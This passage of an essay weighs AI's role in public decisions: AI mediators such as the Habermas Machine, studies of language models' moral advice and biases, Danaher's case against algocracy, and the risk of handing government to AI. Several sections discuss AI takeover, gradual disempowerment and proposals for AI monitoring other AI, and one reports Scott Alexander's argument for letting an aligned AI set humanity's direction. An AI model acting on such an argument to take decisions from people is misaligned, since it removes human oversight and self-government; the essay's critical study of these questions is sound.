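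The experiments involved 5,734 participants, according to the paper's abstract. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56 per cent. An even split would be 50 per cent, so the machine's advantage was real but modest. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

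The effect on agreement is more impressive. Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided after the machine's mediation, whereas participants who only saw one another's opinions did not move closer together, so learning what others thought does not alone explain the change. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that statements revised after critiques also won more approval than first drafts, even after accounting for the extra time and effort people put in.

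These measures of preference and agreement don't show that a group reached a good answer. People may agree on a statement because it leaves out the difficult part. In an invented example, five residents rate three statements about summer concerts from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Concerts should end at ten | 7, 6, 3, 2, 1 | 3.8 |
| Concerts should end at midnight | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3.8 |
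| Concerts should continue, with respect for people who need sleep | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 |

The last statement has the highest average, and three of the five residents prefer it to each of the others. A system that searches for endorsement should choose it, but it sets no time for the music to stop, so somebody will still have to pick one. The high ratings for clarity suggest that people did not prefer the real machine's statements simply because they were vague, but a clear description of what a group has in common can still leave the trade-off unresolved.

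The machine's weighting of opinions also involved a value judgement. It weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers when working from people's first opinions, but gave minority views more than their share after the critiques. A good human chair might do that on purpose, so that four people don't ignore the fifth. Whether it is a fault depends on how much a minority's objections should count, and the participants had no say in that.

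Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's point that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may therefore make it harder for people to work out together what they think, which is the purpose of deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) credits the machine with pushing people beyond their first opinions, but notes that participants can't talk to one another directly. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the relationships on which democratic participation depends. A hypothetical councillor could learn what people in the old town want by reading a fair summary of their complaints, without having to face a neighbour whom her vote would keep awake.

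However, the machine only writes drafts, which people accept or reject, so the experiments are better evidence for AI as a mediator than as a ruler.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Mediators such as the Habermas Machine can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how much deliberation there can be. The proposal raises a difficulty for the five-step argument, which predicts that automation will free people to deliberate. If people delegate the deliberation too, because they lack the time or patience, their remaining role shrinks to instructing a representative and perhaps checking what it agreed to.

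### Machine advice on moral questions

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a language model's moral advice with an expert's. They asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to advise on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

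The word "correct" is misleading here, because the study measured only how correct the advice seemed to readers. People who need advice on a dilemma are not in a strong position to judge it, and language models write fluent, considerate prose. Still, if the public trusts a model's moral advice as much as a well-known philosopher's, many people will act on it whether or not it deserves their trust.

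A model's moral advice can be tested for consistency even when nobody agrees on the right answers. Suppose a woman asks a model whether she should tell her brother about his wife's affair, and then asks whether she should keep quiet about it. If the model answers no to both, one answer must be wrong, whichever moral theory is right. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, also from 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" however the question was phrased, so rewording it could reverse their advice. The models were also more biased than people towards doing nothing when action and inaction both had drawbacks. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which suggests that developers could reduce them.

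*MoReBench*, a third project from 2025, comes closer to testing the quality of moral reasoning. Philosophers and other experts listed what a good answer to each of a thousand scenarios should consider or avoid, and the researchers scored models against these lists. Performance in mathematics, coding and science did not predict the scores. That is a reason for caution about industry insiders' belief, based on breakthroughs in mathematics, that superintelligence is close. But the scores measure agreement with the experts who wrote the lists, and other philosophers might have written different ones.

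The models in these studies are already old, and later versions may not have the same faults, so basing the human role on those faults would be unwise. It is harder to decide whether people should keep the last word if machines do become better at weighing values.

### Legitimacy and its price in lives

The philosopher John Danaher gave the best-known argument that better decisions are not enough. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, a paper of 2016, he used "algocracy" for government by algorithm. He modelled his argument on David Estlund's objection to *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. The case for epistocracy is simple:

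1. Some public decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on who makes them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. So those people should have authority over the rest.

Estlund rejects the third step. Someone can be right about what a town should do without having any right to impose it, just as a guest who knows more about cooking has no right to take over the kitchen. Citizens can also reasonably disagree about who the wise people are. In Danaher's version, algorithms take the place of the wise. He thinks a public decision needs both a good outcome and a procedure that the people affected can take part in and understand. An algorithm may produce a good outcome while making the procedure impossible to follow, even for the officials who run it.

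He considered two responses to algocracy. People could resist it by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would then lose what the algorithms do well. Or they could accommodate it by making systems easier to understand or giving people tools to keep up with them. He concluded pessimistically that neither response would probably succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

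The participants in the 2026 dispute make the same point more plainly. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what stage most of humanity would consent to one. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, extends the objection to the whole attempt to build machines that can replace people, since "no one voted for this". That is true, but people have rarely voted on a technology before companies built it. The complaint is stronger against a handover, which would change who governs.

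Scott Alexander, an influential blogger, defends delegation in a recent essay that Teslo quotes. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully *aligned*, meaning that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. The logic is that people who insist on deciding, even after finding a better judge of what they care about, accept a worse world in order to have chosen it themselves.

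But the argument depends mostly on the AI being aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that it is. Someone also has to declare the AI aligned on behalf of everyone who will live under it, and this decision needs legitimacy as much as any other. An AI that shared people's values would presumably also give weight to their wish to govern themselves, and might hand many decisions back to them.

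A more serious reply to Danaher is that keeping the decision with people could lead to more deaths. In the lung simulations, counting urgency double led to 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list. If a machine found weights that prevented those deaths without making anyone else worse off, a committee that kept its own weights out of attachment to its authority would be letting people die for the sake of a legitimate procedure.

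In that example, however, the machine's weights are better for some people and worse for nobody, so there is no trade-off between values. The committee can adopt them and keep its authority. The real choice was between fewer deaths on the waiting list and longer survival afterwards, so calling either set of weights "better" favours one of those goals. Saving lives is therefore a clearer reason to consider the machine's advice than to give it the final say.

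People can still do harm by being slow or stubborn. Suppose a machine proposes one undisputed improvement a month, each of which saves ten lives in every month it is in force, and a committee takes a month to approve each one. The delays would lead to 120 deaths a year. The committee could avoid most of these deaths by letting improvements of an agreed kind take effect at once and reviewing them afterwards, with the power to reverse them. If it mistakenly rejects an improvement, the resulting deaths are a real harm of self-rule. Amodei accepts some harm of this kind when he says that people should sometimes stay in charge even if they decide worse, but he has not said how much he would accept.

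### Answering to the people affected

People who lose by an official's decision can demand reasons, sue, or vote against whoever appointed the official, but they can't do any of this to a program. A machine that wrongly ranks a patient last also loses nothing, while an official who does so may have to live among the people affected and can feel ashamed.

A defender of delegation can reply that someone still answers for the machine. The company or agency that runs it can pay damages, and a legislature can dismiss the people in charge. Human officials often answer for very little. The Lung Transplant Foundation, for example, received only an acknowledgement when it asked why the weights had changed. Software can also be easier to examine than a person. To find out whether a program treats Black defendants more harshly, an investigator can change the defendant's race in a file and run the program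 again. An investigator can't repeat a judge's decision this way, so economists in Virginia needed many years of sentencing records to detect the pattern.

This is a good reply, but it depends on access, and families in Allegheny County aren't allowed to see the score that may have led to an investigator's visit. The reply is also weakest for the systems the dispute was about. A legislature can hold an agency to account for its software only while the software can still be switched off and the work done another way.

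### Values that people form by choosing

Ruth Chang's theory of commitment is one version of the idea that choosing helps to create people's values, but people can find the general idea plausible without accepting her account of hard choices. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people develop their powers of judgement only by using them, and that someone who lets others choose their plan of life needs only the ability to imitate. Residents who have argued for years about noise in their town may have learned to care about people they used to ignore. If a machine had set the noise limit in the first year, even correctly, they would not have developed that concern.

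The Habermas Machine experiment offers some support, since people's opinions changed when they had to respond to a shared statement. But they changed with a machine's help, so the experiment can also support the opposite conclusion, that people can keep forming their values while AI does much of the work.

A machine's advice can still do harm, though, because the person who has the last word may just repeat it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave people advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice swayed their judgement even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

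The obvious objection is that most people never take part in the decisions this argument is meant to protect. Twelve committee members voted on the lung weights, and a board overruled them. Handing that decision to a machine would have deprived a few dozen people of a chance to develop their values, while a longer life gives a patient thousands of further choices. The argument is a much stronger defence of people's control over their own lives. For public decisions, it supports including more people, which AI mediators might help with, but it gives little support for leaving those decisions to small panels of experts.

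### Errors that nobody can reverse

A mistaken policy is usually tolerable because people can notice the harm and change the policy. If they have given up the power to change it, one serious mistake may be permanent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that human government produces 100 units of value a year and AI government produces 110, but that the AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a disastrous error.

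| Over 100 years | Expected total value |
|---|---|
| Human government, no disasters | 10,000 |
| AI government, each disaster costs one year's value | 10,890 |
| AI government, the first disaster ends all value | about 6,900 |
| Human government with the same risk of a final disaster | about 6,280 |

The better decisions are worth a 1 per cent risk of disaster if people can recover from it, but if they can't, the expected loss is about four times the gain. The best reply, in the last row, is that human government can also end in a final disaster, such as a nuclear war, and if AI would make that less likely, handing power over is the more cautious choice. Nobody knows either probability. But people have run their own affairs for a long time and have no experience of the alternative, so the burden of proof reasonably lies with those who propose a step that can't be undone. Delay is not automatically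 the cautious choice, though, because deaths can't be undone either.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any single step of this kind. Governments and companies have had to respond to what people want, partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens, and votes and purchases may lose their influence even if nobody abolishes them. Each decision to delegate could look sensible. This is a serious problem for Amodei's distinction, because a society could refuse to let AI govern and still lose control by automating one task after another.

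Ball doubts that the process is as fast as many in the industry assume. In his lecture, he said that people who had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about forecasts, but employment is a poor measure of who decides, because a loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends still has a job.

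Ball also said he would be wrong if autonomous AI companies started to beat those that people run, in which case many basic principles of liberalism might have to go. Such competition could make human control hard to maintain, because a firm or country that insists on human decisions might fall behind one that does not. Mowshowitz thinks the suggested alternatives to handover either involve something worse or are too unstable to last. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. The proposal would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

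Mowshowitz also reports a more modest request from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. Apollo wants AI companies to tell the government how much of their work on new models they have automated. That would not give anyone the last word, but without this information the government can't know how much of the final say people still have.
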